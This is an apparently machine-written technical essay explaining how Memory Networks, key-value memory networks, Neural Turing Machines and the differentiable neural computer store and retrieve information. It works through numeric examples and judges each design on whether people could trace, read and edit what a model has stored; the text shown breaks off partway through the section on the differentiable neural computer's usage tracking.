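# Memory Networks, Neural Turing Machines and Key-Value Memory Networks as Precedents for Inspectable Model Memory

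## What explicit memory is and what it means to inspect it

In neural network research, explicit memory is a store divided into slots from which a network can fetch particular items. An ordinary neural network instead holds what it knows in many numbers that training has adjusted together, with no labelled place to look for a given fact. From 2014 onwards, research groups at Facebook and Google DeepMind built networks with an external memory, an array of stored items that the network reads, and sometimes writes, while it runs. They mainly wanted networks that were better at answering questions and learning simple algorithms, though some groups also found that they could watch the memory in use. Since late 2024, slots have returned in a different form inside large language models, along with the hope that people might check and correct what such a model has learned.

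The main designs came out within two years of one another. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2015), first posted in October 2014, described a network that stores sentences and retrieves the ones relevant to a question. Shortly afterwards, *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) presented a network that learns to write to its memory as well as read it. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) made Facebook's original memory network trainable from questions and answers alone. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) split each memory slot into one part for matching and another for answering. DeepMind published the neural Turing machine's successor, the differentiable neural computer, in *Nature* in 2016 as *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*.

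Content-addressable networks, such as the one John Hopfield published in 1982, could already recall a stored pattern from part of it, but they kept many patterns in the same weights, as Ba, Hinton and colleagues point out in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016). Stack-augmented networks came closer to a separate store. In *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (1993), Sun, Giles and colleagues trained a recurrent network to push symbols onto an external stack and pop them off. They then extracted from it a discrete automaton that correctly recognised unseen strings of any length in simple artificial languages such as balanced parentheses.

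### Weights, activations and the hidden state

A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The network learns its weights during training, and in normal use they stay the same from one input to the next. It computes its activations anew for each input. Training usually uses gradient descent, which calculates how the error on some examples would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

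A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest version the state after item $t$ is

$$h_t = s(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the current item, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state, $W_h$, $W_x$ and $b$ are weights, and $s$ is a fixed function such as tanh. Whatever the network retains about the opening of a story has to survive inside $h$, and each step recomputes the whole of $h$. The state is also small beside the weights. Ba and colleagues give its capacity as proportional to the number of hidden units, $H$, whereas the matrix that links the units to one another grows with $H^2$. A network with 100 hidden units has 100 numbers for the story so far and 10,000 weights in $W_h$ alone.

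Weston and colleagues argued that a recurrent network's memory was typically "too small" and "not compartmentalized enough" to recall facts accurately, because the network compresses everything into dense vectors (lists of numbers). As evidence, they cited the difficulty recurrent networks had in copying a sequence they had just read. Sukhbaatar and colleagues similarly described the state of recurrent networks as "latent and inherently unstable over long timescales".

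The complaint about size needs qualification. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained several kinds of recurrent network after thorough tuning and found that all of them could store roughly one real number from the input per hidden unit. They concluded that, contrary to common belief, this capacity was not the practical limit on performance. However, they measured how well a network could hold a single input vector, which is different from holding a list of facts. A toy experiment by Ba and colleagues is closer to that task. The network read a string such as c9k8j3f1, in which each letter is paired with a digit, and then had to give the digit for one of the letters. A standard gated recurrent network (an LSTM) got 60.81% of the answers wrong with 20 hidden units, 1.85% with 50 and none with 100.

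So a larger state can solve the problem when the list is short. It could hardly do so for the 14 million sentences that Weston and colleagues put in one of their memories, because the state would have to be enormous and its weight matrix would grow with the square of the state's size. Making the state larger also doesn't divide it into compartments. The 100-unit network answers every question correctly, but its design doesn't assign the pair "k, 8" to any particular unit, so a person who wanted to change the 8 to a 7 would not know which of the 100 numbers in its state to alter.

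According to *Hierarchical Memory Networks* (2016), once a network has stored a vector in a memory slot, the vector is copied forward from step to step, so it can carry information across very long gaps.

### Finding the right slot

To read from a memory, the network computes a vector called the query from the question, compares it with keys, and gets back values. Miller and colleagues used facts about films, where the key can be a film together with a relation ("Blade Runner, directed by") and the value is the rest of the fact ("Ridley Scott"). In the simplest designs the key and the value are the same.

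Take a memory with three facts about *Blade Runner*: its director (Ridley Scott), a writer credited on it (Philip K. Dick) and its year of release (1982). Someone asks who directed the film. The network scores each key against the query, usually by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose the scores come out as 4, 1 and 0. A function called softmax turns them into shares:

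$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of slot $i$. Here $e^4$ is about 54.6, $e^1$ about 2.7 and $e^0$ exactly 1, which makes 58.3 in total, so the shares are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (they add up to one before rounding). These shares are the read weights, which are activations in spite of their name, because the network computes them anew for each question. It then multiplies each value vector by its read weight and adds the results. What it gets back is mostly "Ridley Scott" with a trace of the other two.

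Read weights are easy to misread because they depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same weights of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A weight of 0.94 therefore marks the best match in the memory, which may still be a poor match. The weights would add up to one even if the memory held nothing about the director.

Blending of this kind is soft reading. Hard reading uses only the best slot or the best few, as the original memory network did by taking the sentence with the highest score. *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning*, a survey by Correia and Colombini (2021), makes much the same distinction between mechanisms that suppress everything they do not select and mechanisms that give everything some weight, and it classes the neural Turing machine as soft. Graves and colleagues themselves called its reads "blurry".

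Researchers preferred soft reading because it made training easier. If the network picks one winner, a slight change in a score usually leaves the winner unchanged, so gradient descent gets no signal about which way to move the weights. Weston and colleagues got round this by labelling the sentences that supported the answer to each training question. With softmax in place of the hard choice, a slight change in a score always changes the output slightly, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues could train without those labels.

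With soft reading, what the network did becomes harder to follow as the memory grows. Adding a thousand irrelevant slots to the film example, each scoring 0, lowers the director's read weight from 0.94 to about 0.05, and the new slots together take about 94% of the blend. Training can counter this by pushing the scores further apart, and the neural Turing machine has a multiplier that sharpens the weights. Modern memory layers compromise by keeping only the highest-scoring slots and applying softmax to those, as in *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024).

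### Memory written at run time and memory trained into weights

A slot can get its contents in two very different ways, and this difference matters most when comparing the designs of the 2010s with today's memory layers.

A memory network fills its memory while it runs, storing each sentence of a story the user provides in its own slot. Weston and colleagues state that this continues after training, when the weights no longer change. Replacing the story therefore replaces the contents of the memory without retraining. The neural Turing machine also writes at run time, but its controller, the network that operates the memory, generates the vectors it writes.

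A memory layer in a language model has slots, each with a key and a value. Berges and colleagues describe these keys and values as "trainable parameters, as opposed to activations". Gradient descent adjusts them, as it does every other weight, to make the model better at predicting a very large body of text. Nobody enters facts by hand, so whatever a slot ends up holding is a by-product of that training.

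Being written at run time and being divided into slots are separate properties of a memory. The best-known designs of 2014 to 2016 had both, but some designs have only one. *Memorizing All for Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2019) contrasts earlier networks, which used their memory temporarily for each input, with its own memory, which stores representations of the whole training set and stays fixed after training. The fast weights of Ba and colleagues are written at run time but have no slots, because each new state adds its trace to one shared matrix, on top of the fading traces of earlier states.

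The two kinds of memory hold different things, which matters for inspection. After a network reads a story, its memory holds what it was given to read. Its ordinary weights still hold what it learned, which is how to match questions to sentences and turn a sentence into an answer, and those weights are no easier to read than before. The slots of a memory layer do hold part of what the model learned, so they are a more interesting target for anyone checking a language model. They are also less convenient to inspect, because no person or program put known text in them.

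### Three tests for an inspectable memory

For these designs, oversight means people checking what a system has learned and correcting it where it is wrong. A memory can help with this in several ways, which are easy to confuse when a single word such as "interpretable" covers them all.

Traceability means being able to see which slots a given answer used. The read weights already record this. Wayne and Graves (2016) reported in *Differentiable neural computers* that they could visualise which locations the controller was reading as it produced particular answers. Memory layers also leave a short record, since each token (a word or piece of a word) activates between about 0.0002% and 0.03% of the memory parameters, according to *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). However, an answer may not depend on the slots with the largest weights, since the rest of the network may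 make little use of what the memory returns.

Legibility is whether a person can tell what a slot holds. The basic memory network does well here because it stores each sentence in its original form, though this choice was practical rather than a commitment to openness. Weston and colleagues explain in a footnote that stored vectors would become outdated as the weights changed during training, but that vectors might make sense after training because they are faster. Switching to vectors after training would have made the memory much harder for a person to read without making the network worse.

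A memory allows isolated change if someone can alter, delete or restore a slot and affect only what that slot stores. In the simplest memory network, a write changes only one slot. A conventional layer in a language model doesn't guarantee this. According to *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), an update to any of its weights can alter the model's behaviour on all future inputs. The paper argues that if an update changes only the values of the slots in use, the remaining slots stay frozen, "theoretically" preserving the knowledge in them. The qualifier is justified because, although the frozen slots keep their contents, the model may also use the altered slot to answer questions that nobody had in mind when changing it.

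A memory that passes one of these tests may still fail the others. For example, a filing cabinet might hold documents in a cipher that nobody in the office can read, while a clerk logs every folder he opens. The log shows which folders went into each decision, and anyone can remove a folder or put it back without disturbing the others, so the cabinet passes on traceability and isolated change but fails on legibility. A company's price database might pass on legibility and fail on the other two. Every row is in plain English, but if the system doesn't log its lookups, no one can tell which rows went into last month's quotation. If old invoices take their figures from the current price list, correcting one price will silently change invoices that were right when the company sent them.

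Softmax complicates deletion even in a memory that looks well behaved. Removing the director's slot from the three facts about *Blade Runner* leaves the other two slots unchanged. But the next time someone asks who directed the film, the remaining scores are 1 and 0, which softmax turns into read weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the memory returns mostly "Philip K. Dick". To get a blank instead, the designer would have to add, for example, a minimum score below which the network ignores the memory, or a "no answer" slot that gets the highest score when nothing else matches.

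## How memory networks and key-value memory networks store and find facts

Hard reading would not have solved the problem of the deleted director, because a network that always takes the best slot would have returned "Philip K. Dick" outright. The first memory network read its memory this way, picking one sentence, or one and then another, and working out its answer from those. End-to-end memory networks replaced hard reading with softmax in 2015, and key-value memory networks kept softmax in 2016.

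### The memory network of 2014

Weston and colleagues began with a general scheme consisting of a memory and four components, called I, G, O and R. I (input feature map) converts each incoming text into the network's internal form. G (generalisation) updates the memory, and they gave it that name because a network could compress its memories as it stored them. O (output feature map) reads the memory using the question, and R (response) turns O's output into an answer. Each component could be anything from a hand-written rule to a neural network.

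In the version Weston and colleagues built for text, the network puts each sentence in the next empty slot and never revises an earlier one. They suggested that a network with a full memory might score each slot's usefulness and overwrite the least useful, but they had not tried it. According to *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021), memory network designs left out forgetting and updating, and were hard to scale because the number of slots grows in proportion to the data.

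"Memory Networks" uses a story of six sentences as an example. Joe and Fred go to the kitchen, where Joe picks up the milk. Joe then goes to the office, leaves the milk there and moves on to the bathroom. The sentences fill slots 1 to 6 in order, so "Joe travelled to the office" is in slot 4 and "Joe left the milk" is in slot 5. The question is "Where is the milk now?"

Component O scores every slot against the question $x$ and keeps the highest:

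$$o_1 = \arg\max_i \; s_O(x, m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the sentence in slot $i$ and $s_O$ is the scoring function. The winner is slot 5, "Joe left the milk", which doesn't name a place. So O searches again, this time scoring each slot against the question and the first sentence together:

$$o_2 = \arg\max_i \; s_O([x, m_{o_1}], m_i)$$

This finds slot 4, "Joe travelled to the office". R then scores every word in the vocabulary against the question and the two sentences, and "office" scores highest.

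The scoring function treats a text as a bag of words, recording which words occur but not their order. A learned matrix $U$ turns each bag into a short vector (100 numbers in the story experiments), and the score is the dot product of the two vectors. In the second search, a sentence's score is therefore the sum of how well it matches the question and how well it matches "Joe left the milk". The second part brings Joe into the search, although the question doesn't mention him.

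Word matching alone can't pick the right slot, because slots 1 and 6 are also about where Joe went. The right slot records the last place he went before he left the milk. Weston and colleagues therefore gave the network information about when it wrote each slot. The network goes through the memory comparing the best sentence so far with the next one, using three yes-or-no features that indicate which of the two is older and whether each is newer than the text it is searching from. Because of these pairwise comparisons, a slot no longer has a score of its own, and only the winner is left at the end.

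New stories also contain new words, for which $U$ has no useful entry. Weston and colleagues therefore recorded which words had appeared to the left and right of each word, so that the network could represent an unknown word by its neighbours. During training, they sometimes treated familiar words as unseen. A network trained on simulated stories failed completely without this addition, but with it could follow the ring to Mount Doom in a short *Lord of the Rings* story whose names had not appeared in its training data.

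Scoring every slot becomes slow when there are 14 million of them. *Memory Networks* sped this up by sorting the slots into buckets and scoring only those that shared a bucket with the question. When each bucket stood for a single word, this left about 13,000 candidates per question but lowered accuracy considerably, because a fact that shared no word with the question could never be chosen. When each bucket stood for a group of words with similar vectors, 177,000 candidates remained, about one-eightieth of the total, and accuracy hardly changed.

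### Labelled supporting facts

Gradient descent can't train through the step that picks the highest-scoring memory, so Weston and colleagues trained the network on questions with labelled supporting sentences. For the milk question, the labels would mark "Joe left the milk" as the first sentence to pick and "Joe travelled to the office" as the second. At test time the network got only the story and the question.

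Training then pushes the score of the right sentence above the scores of the others by at least a margin $\gamma$, which they set to 0.1. In the basic version the penalty for a wrong sentence $\bar f$ in the first search is

$$\max(0,\; \gamma - s_O(x, m_{o_1}) + s_O(x, \bar f))$$

If the right sentence scores 0.50 and a wrong one 0.45, the penalty is 0.05, and training adjusts the weights to widen the gap. If the wrong one scores 0.30, the penalty is zero. The second search and the choice of answer word have penalties of the same form. The penalty for the second search is calculated using the correct first sentence, even when the network would have chosen a wrong one, so the network always learns the second search from the right starting point.

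These labels took almost no effort to produce in the story experiments, because the program that generated the stories, by moving four characters and three objects between five rooms, also tracked where everything was. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) used a similar simulation to generate the bAbI tasks, 20 sets of toy questions that each test one skill, such as counting or chaining two facts. The data marks the relevant statements for every question, and researchers can choose whether to use the marks in training. For a question about where the football is, the marked statements are that John is in the playground and that he picked up the football, while the statement that Bob went to the kitchen is irrelevant and unmarked.

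Outside a simulation, somebody has to supply the labels. For this reason, lecture slides from SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, describe the method as "only feasible for simple tasks". In their experiment with 14 million facts, Weston and colleagues used a single search and questions already paired with a fact. They named training from questions and answers alone as important future work.

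The labels do make the network easier to follow, because they train it to rely on the sentences a person would cite as the reason for the answer. Without them, a network can learn to use any slot that happens to lead to the right answer.

### Why the memory held text

The basic memory network stores sentences as text because stored vectors would become outdated as training changes the matrix $U$ used to make them. Suppose $U$ represents "milk" as (1, 0) when the network stores "Joe left the milk" as a vector. A thousand training steps later, $U$ represents "milk" as (0, 1). The network now uses the new $U$ to turn a question about the milk into a vector and compares it with the stored one. The product of the two "milk" vectors is zero, so the word in the question no longer matches the same word in the memory.

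Storing the text avoids this, because the network can turn it into a vector again with the current weights each time. Switching to vectors after training would be safe only until someone resumed training. They would then need the original text to rebuild every stored vector.

### End-to-end memory networks

Sukhbaatar and colleagues set out to get rid of the labels. Their network also starts from the sentences of a story, and on each pass it converts them into vectors afresh, so nothing goes stale. It converts each sentence twice, with two different learned matrices. One matrix produces $m_i$, which the network searches, and the other produces $c_i$, which it returns. A third matrix turns the question into the query $u$. One hop then consists of three steps:

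$$p_i = \text{softmax}(u \cdot m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i c_i, \qquad u' = u + o$$

The first two steps are soft reading, and the third adds the memory's output to the query to get $u'$, which the next hop uses as its query. Most of the experiments used three hops. After the last hop, a final matrix and another softmax turn the query into an answer.

The milk story shows how one hop leads to the next. In the invented example below, each vector has three numbers, which stand for milk, Joe and the office. The question is about milk, so the first query is (4, 0, 0).

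| Sentence | $m_i$ (searched) | $c_i$ (returned) | Weight, hop 1 | Weight, hop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe left the milk | (1, 0, 0) | (−4, 4, 0) | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Joe travelled to the office | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 4) | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Fred went to the kitchen | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first hop returns about (−3.86, 3.86, 0.07). Adding this to the query gives (0.14, 3.86, 0.07), so the second hop searches for Joe. It finds his trip to the office and puts a large number in the third position, which the final matrix can map to the word "office".

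The −4 cancels the milk component of the original query. The query is a running sum, so without the −4 that component would have remained, and the second hop would still have given most weight to "Joe left the milk". In a real network, training has to find arrangements like this, and the numbers in the vectors have no labels such as "milk" and "Joe".

Because the soft version learns from the answers alone, it can also be trained on tasks that have no supporting facts to label. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained the same design to predict the next word of ordinary text, with one earlier word in each slot. They also trained the hard-reading network without labels, using a rule of thumb that the first supporting sentence must share a word with the question and the second must share words with both the first sentence and the answer. This network made far more errors than the soft version, but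 the network trained with labels did best.

The 2014 network answered the milk question from two sentences, and no other sentence could add anything to its answer. The 2015 network gave up this definite choice of slot and blends every sentence in its memory at every hop. Its memory holds at most the 50 most recent sentences, so with three hops a single answer can involve up to 150 read weights.

The weights also don't fully show how much each slot contributed, because the network multiplies them by the returned vectors. A slot with a weight of 0.1 and a returned vector of length 10 adds slightly more to the result than a slot with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 1. The network also adds the question to the final sum, so its answer can in principle depend little on its memory. Sukhbaatar and colleagues were instead concerned that smooth lookups might not scale to larger memories, and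 they planned to try something like the buckets of the 2014 design.

### Key-value memory networks

The words that make a fact easy to find are often different from the words that answer the question. Miller and colleagues let the designer choose a key that resembles the questions it should match and a separate value that resembles the answer.

Key-value memory networks store each film fact as a triple, with the subject and relation (*Blade Runner*, directed by) as the key and the object (Ridley Scott) as the value. The network answers the question "Who directed *Blade Runner*?" in four steps.

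1. Key hashing. An index fetches the slots whose keys share at least one word with the question, leaving out words that are too common to be useful. This brings up the film's director, writers, actors, year and tags, and leaves most of the memory untouched.
2. Key addressing. The network computes read weights for these keys. The key with the relation "directed by" should come out on top.
3. Value reading. The network blends the values by weight, which gives a vector close to the one for Ridley Scott.
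4. Query update. The network adds the result to the query and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix, $q_2 = R_1(q + o)$. It can then repeat the addressing and reading steps with the new query.

After the last hop, the network compares the query with every possible answer, such as all the people and films in the database, and returns the closest match.

The network does the hashing only once, which is a limitation when the answer takes two steps, as with "What else did the director of Blade Runner make?" The first hop can find Ridley Scott, but the slots that list his other films have "Ridley Scott" in their keys and share no word with the question. The index therefore doesn't fetch them, and the second hop can't read them.

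Miller and colleagues stored every triple twice, the second time with its relation reversed. For the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the second copy has Ridley Scott and the reversed relation as its key and *Blade Runner* as its value. Without this copy, the network would have no suitable key for the question "What did Ridley Scott direct?"

Key-value memory networks were also designed to read ordinary text, since no database is complete. One option was to put a whole sentence in each slot as both key and value, which makes the design equivalent to an end-to-end memory network. Another was to cut the text into windows of a few words, each centred on a name, with the whole window as the key and the name as the value. For example, the Wikipedia article on *Blade Runner* describes a "film directed by Ridley Scott and starring Harrison Ford". Counting each name as one word, this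 is a seven-word window centred on Ridley Scott, so its slot returns "Ridley Scott" when a question matches the words around his name.

The answer to many questions about films is the title of the article, so Miller and colleagues added a second slot for each window, with the article's title as its value and a marker in the key to tell the two kinds of slot apart. Their best variant on Wikipedia text combined windows, titles and a separate vocabulary for the word at the centre of each window.

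### What the designers hoped for

Weston and colleagues wrote that the memory "effectively acts as a (dynamic) knowledge base". They argued that a memory of raw sentences would be less brittle than systems that extract facts from text into a database and answer from that, because extraction may discard details that a later question needs. They also wanted compartments in the memory so that the model could recall facts accurately. Miller and colleagues hoped that separate keys and values would let people build prior knowledge about a task into the memory, as they did by adding reversed triples and article titles.

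These are hopes about performance and flexibility. The idea that such memories would help people check a network comes mostly from later readers. *Sequential Interpretability*, a 2020 survey, treats the end-to-end memory network as a form of attention, which weights parts of an input by relevance, and argues that looking at attention weights helps explain a model's predictions.

In *Facts as Experts*, Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020) argued that the knowledge in large language models was "inaccessible to inspection and interpretation" and went out of date as the world changed. They therefore attached a key-value memory of facts to a language model. Each key was a subject and relation, and its value was the matching objects, almost exactly as in Miller and colleagues' design. For example, the key "Charles Darwin, born in" returns "United Kingdom". Users could add or change facts by editing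 the memory, with no further training.

Their design also included a special slot for "no relevant fact". When the network gives this slot a high probability, it relies mostly on the language model's prediction rather than what the memory returned. This is one way to handle a memory that always returns something, although the language model it falls back on is the opaque part of the system.

### The three tests on paper

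The 2014 network's answers are the easiest to trace. Its record of an answer is a pair of slot numbers, and R works only from the question and those two sentences. Weston and colleagues could attribute its mistakes on the simulated stories to picking the wrong sentence. To trace an answer from the end-to-end or key-value network, a reader has to consider a whole set of weights for each hop. A key-value network's record should also include the list of slots that hashing let through, because the weights don't show when the right slot was left out.

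The 2014 network's slots seem just as legible, because they hold plain sentences, but a person can get more information from a slot than the network uses. The basic scoring function treats "The office is north of the bedroom" and "The bedroom is north of the office" as the same bag of words. Weston, Bordes and colleagues wrote one of their tasks to catch this confusion, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues added a way of encoding word order. In a key-value memory, slots that hold film facts are easier to read correctly because the relation is explicit. Slots that hold text windows are harder. The window around Ridley Scott is in plain English but doesn't name the film, so a person who read only that slot could not tell what he had directed.

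Isolated change is hardest to judge from the designs alone. In all three networks, anyone can alter one slot without changing the others, but whether that corrects the system depends on where else the same information is stored. The version of the 2014 network that handles new words also stores lists of neighbouring words, and deleting a sentence from its slot would leave those lists unchanged. In the film memory, correcting a film's director requires changing two slots. If someone forgets the reversed copy, the network will give the new director when asked about the film but still credit the film to the old director when asked about him.

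*TANSAR* (2026) examines a subtler problem, caused by similar keys, in an older kind of key-value memory that adds all its associations together in a single matrix. A query $s$ returns $\sum_i \beta_i (k_i \cdot s)\, v_i$, where $\beta_i$ is the strength of each association. If all the keys are at right angles, a query that equals one key returns only that key's value. But a language encoder produces similar keys for related facts, which also helps a reworded question find the right fact. Suppose two keys of length 1 have a dot product of 0.6 and both associations have strength 1. Asking for the first then returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$, so removing the second fact changes the answer to a question about the first. Memory networks keep their slots separate, so they don't mix the stored contents in this way, although softmax still gives some weight to slots with similar keys.

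A larger difficulty appears when the rest of the system also stores facts. A small network trained on simulated stories has few facts in its weights that could compete with its memory, whereas a language model has many. When Verga and colleagues changed facts in the memory to contradict the model's training text, the model gave the new answer to only 30% of the questions. They expected deleting facts to be harder still and left it to future research.

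## How neural Turing machines and differentiable neural computers read and write

The memory network of 2014 put each sentence in the next empty slot and never changed it. A neural Turing machine is trained only to produce the right answers, and through that training it must learn what to store, where to put it and when to replace it. Its slots hold vectors made by the controller instead of text, so they lose the legibility that the memory network had by default. How well the design allows one memory to be changed without affecting others depends on how precisely each write targets particular slots.

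### The controller, the memory matrix and the heads

The memory is a matrix in which each row is a slot holding a list of numbers. Graves and colleagues used 128 slots of 20 numbers each. The controller is an ordinary neural network, either feedforward, with no activations carried over between steps, or recurrent, such as an LSTM. At each step it takes in the next input item and what the machine read from memory on the previous step. It then produces an output and a set of numbers that control how the machine reads and writes memory.

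The outputs that drive one read or write operation form a "head". The name comes from the Turing machine, Alan Turing's imaginary computer, whose head moves along a tape reading and writing one symbol at a time. Graves and colleagues also compare the controller to a computer's processor and the matrix to its RAM. But an instruction in a real computer names one address, whereas a head in a neural Turing machine gives every slot $i$ a weight $w_t(i)$ between 0 and 1, and these weights add up to one. A read head returns the blend

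$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, M_t(i)$$

where $M_t(i)$ is the content of slot $i$ at step $t$. End-to-end memory networks use the same kind of soft reading, but only for a few hops per question. The neural Turing machine reads at every step of a sequence.

Graves and colleagues reset the memory at the start of each sequence, so someone inspecting the matrix will find only what the machine has stored since then. Their 2014 paper doesn't specify what the slots hold before the first write, as Collier and Beel noted in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018), so the initial contents vary between implementations.

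### Erasing and adding

Graves and colleagues modelled writing on the gates that an LSTM uses to forget old information and let in new. Besides its weights, a write head produces an erase vector $e_t$ and an add vector $a_t$. Each slot first loses a share of its old content and then gains a share of the new:

$$\tilde M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\,\big(1 - w_t(i)\,e_t\big), \qquad M_t(i) = \tilde M_t(i) + w_t(i)\,a_t$$

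The multiplication works entry by entry, and the entries of $e_t$ lie between 0 and 1, so a head can erase some of the numbers in a slot and leave the others unchanged. A number drops to zero only if the slot's weight and the matching entry of $e_t$ are both 1.

Suppose three neighbouring slots each hold one number, and the head has to replace the 20 in the middle slot with 50. It erases fully ($e = 1$) and adds 50, but a little of its weight falls outside the middle slot.

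| Slot | Write weight | Before | After erasing | After adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 20 | 4 | 44 |
| Right | 0.1 | 30 | 27 | 32 |

The middle slot keeps a fifth of its old content, and each neighbour loses a tenth of its own and picks up a tenth of the new number. Repeating the write brings the middle slot closer to 50, at 48.8, but moves the neighbours further from their original values, to 17.6 and 33.8. Deletion has the same problem. If the head erases at these weights and adds nothing, the middle slot keeps 20% of its content after one pass, 4% after two and 0.8% after three. After three passes, each neighbour has lost 27% of its content.

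A person with access to the matrix can still set any slot to any value without touching the others, but a slot no longer contains everything that a write put into the memory. If the 50 was a mistake and someone sets the middle slot back to 20, the neighbours stay at 14 and 32, and nothing in the matrix shows that those values are wrong. Repairing them would require the write weights, erase vector and add vector from that step, which the machine doesn't save. A write focused entirely on one slot leaves the neighbours unchanged, but it also erases the old value completely, so restoring that value would require a separate copy.

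How much this matters depends on the weights training produces. When Graves and colleagues looked at a machine trained to copy sequences, its writes focused sharply on one slot at a time, so little would have spilled into other slots. The design doesn't guarantee such sharp focus on other tasks.

### How a head chooses its slots

A head computes its weights in four steps. The first searches memory by content, much as a memory network does. The other three let the head find a slot by its position, which some tasks require. For example, a machine that multiplies $x$ by $y$ has to fetch both numbers whatever their values are, so it can't find them by searching for particular values.

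**Matching by content.** The head produces a key vector $k_t$ and compares it with every slot using cosine similarity $K$, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction and runs from −1 to 1. Softmax turns the results into weights:

$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{e^{\beta_t K(k_t,\, M_t(i))}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_t K(k_t,\, M_t(j))}}$$

The head also produces the key strength $\beta_t$, which often has to be large. Suppose one slot in a memory of 128 matches the key perfectly and scores 1, while the others score 0.2. The perfect match gets less than 2% of the weight with a key strength of 1, and about 96% with a key strength of 10.

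Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, which makes incomplete deletion worse than the percentages above suggest. A slot that keeps a fifth of its old content still points in the same direction, so the old key matches it just as strongly, although the read returns a weaker copy.

The head also compares its key with the whole slot, because the machine has no separate keys and values. The differentiable neural computer searches by content in the same way, and Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) explain why this is a problem in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control*. A network might use one number in a slot as a tag, such as "start of list", and the rest for data. If a slot has 20 numbers, all of them 1 or −1, a search for the tag alone gives the right slot a score of only 0.22, because the data make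 up most of the vector's length.

**Blending with the last position.** The head then mixes these weights with the ones it used on the previous step:

$$w^g_t = g_t\, w^c_t + (1 - g_t)\, w_{t-1}$$

When the gate $g_t$ is 1, the head goes to the location found by the content search, and when $g_t$ is 0, it starts from its previous location.

**Shifting.** Next, the head can move its focus along the slots. It produces shift weights $s_t$, which divide the focus among the allowed moves, for example one slot back, no move and one slot forward:

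$$\tilde w_t(i) = \sum_j w^g_t(j)\, s_t(i - j)$$

The positions wrap around, so the last slot is next to the first. With the gate at 0 and a shift of one place at every step, the head moves through the memory in order, as it would to read back a list. With the gate at 1, it can find a slot by content and move to the one beside it.

Any shift that doesn't put all its weight on a single move blurs the focus. For example, shift weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 mostly keep the head where it is. If the focus starts entirely on one slot, it becomes 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 after one step and 0.01, 0.16, 0.66, 0.16, 0.01 after two. After 20 steps, only about a fifth of the weight is still on the starting slot. Graves and colleagues also tried having the head produce a single number for the move, which blurs the focus whenever the number isn't whole. A shift of 6.7, for instance, gives a weight of 0.3 to a move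 of six places and 0.7 to a move of seven.

**Sharpening.** Finally, the head raises each weight to a power $\gamma_t$, which is at least 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$w_t(i) = \frac{\tilde w_t(i)^{\gamma_t}}{\sum_j \tilde w_t(j)^{\gamma_t}}$$

Squaring the one-step result of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 gives 0.01, 0.64 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.66, gives about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015. A head that repeats the shift, squaring and division at every step keeps about 0.96 of the weight on the right slot for as long as it runs.

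Sharpening strengthens the slot with the largest weight, even if it is the wrong one. If the right slot has a weight of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55, squaring the weights and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.40 and 0.60. According to *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026), a moderately large power can also make the weights so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and the rescaling then divides by zero.

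A head also can't reliably return to its earlier focus, because soft shifts generally have no inverse, as *Lie-Access Neural Turing Machines* (2016) points out. After a shift with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, no further shift can bring the focus back to a single slot, because shift weights can't be negative and so can't cancel the spread. Sharpening can restore a clear peak, but it doesn't recover the head's earlier weights.

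The machine is still traceable in the basic sense that the final weights are exactly the ones it uses to read. They don't show why a slot got its weight, which may have come from the content search, the previous position or a shift. To find out, an observer would also have to log the key, the key strength, the gate, the shift weights and the power. With one read head, one write head and 128 slots, copying a sequence of 20 items takes about 40 steps and produces around 10,000 weights, whereas the 2014 memory network produced two slot numbers for the milk question.

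### Tracking which slots are free

The differentiable neural computer keeps the controller, the matrix, the content search and the erase-then-add write, but it replaces the shifts. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* attributes the change to three weaknesses of the neural Turing machine. The earlier machine stores a list in a run of neighbouring slots but has no way to keep one run from overwriting another. It can't mark a slot as free for reuse, which limits it on long sequences. It also can't recover the order of its writes once the write head jumps to a different part of the memory.

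To manage its space, the new design keeps a usage value between 0 and 1 for every slot. At each step it updates all of them together:

$$u_t = \big(u_{t-1} + w^w_{t-1} - u_{t-1}\, w^w_{t-1}\big)\,\psi_t, \qquad \psi_t = \prod_h \big(1 - f^h_t\, w^h_{t-1}\big)$$

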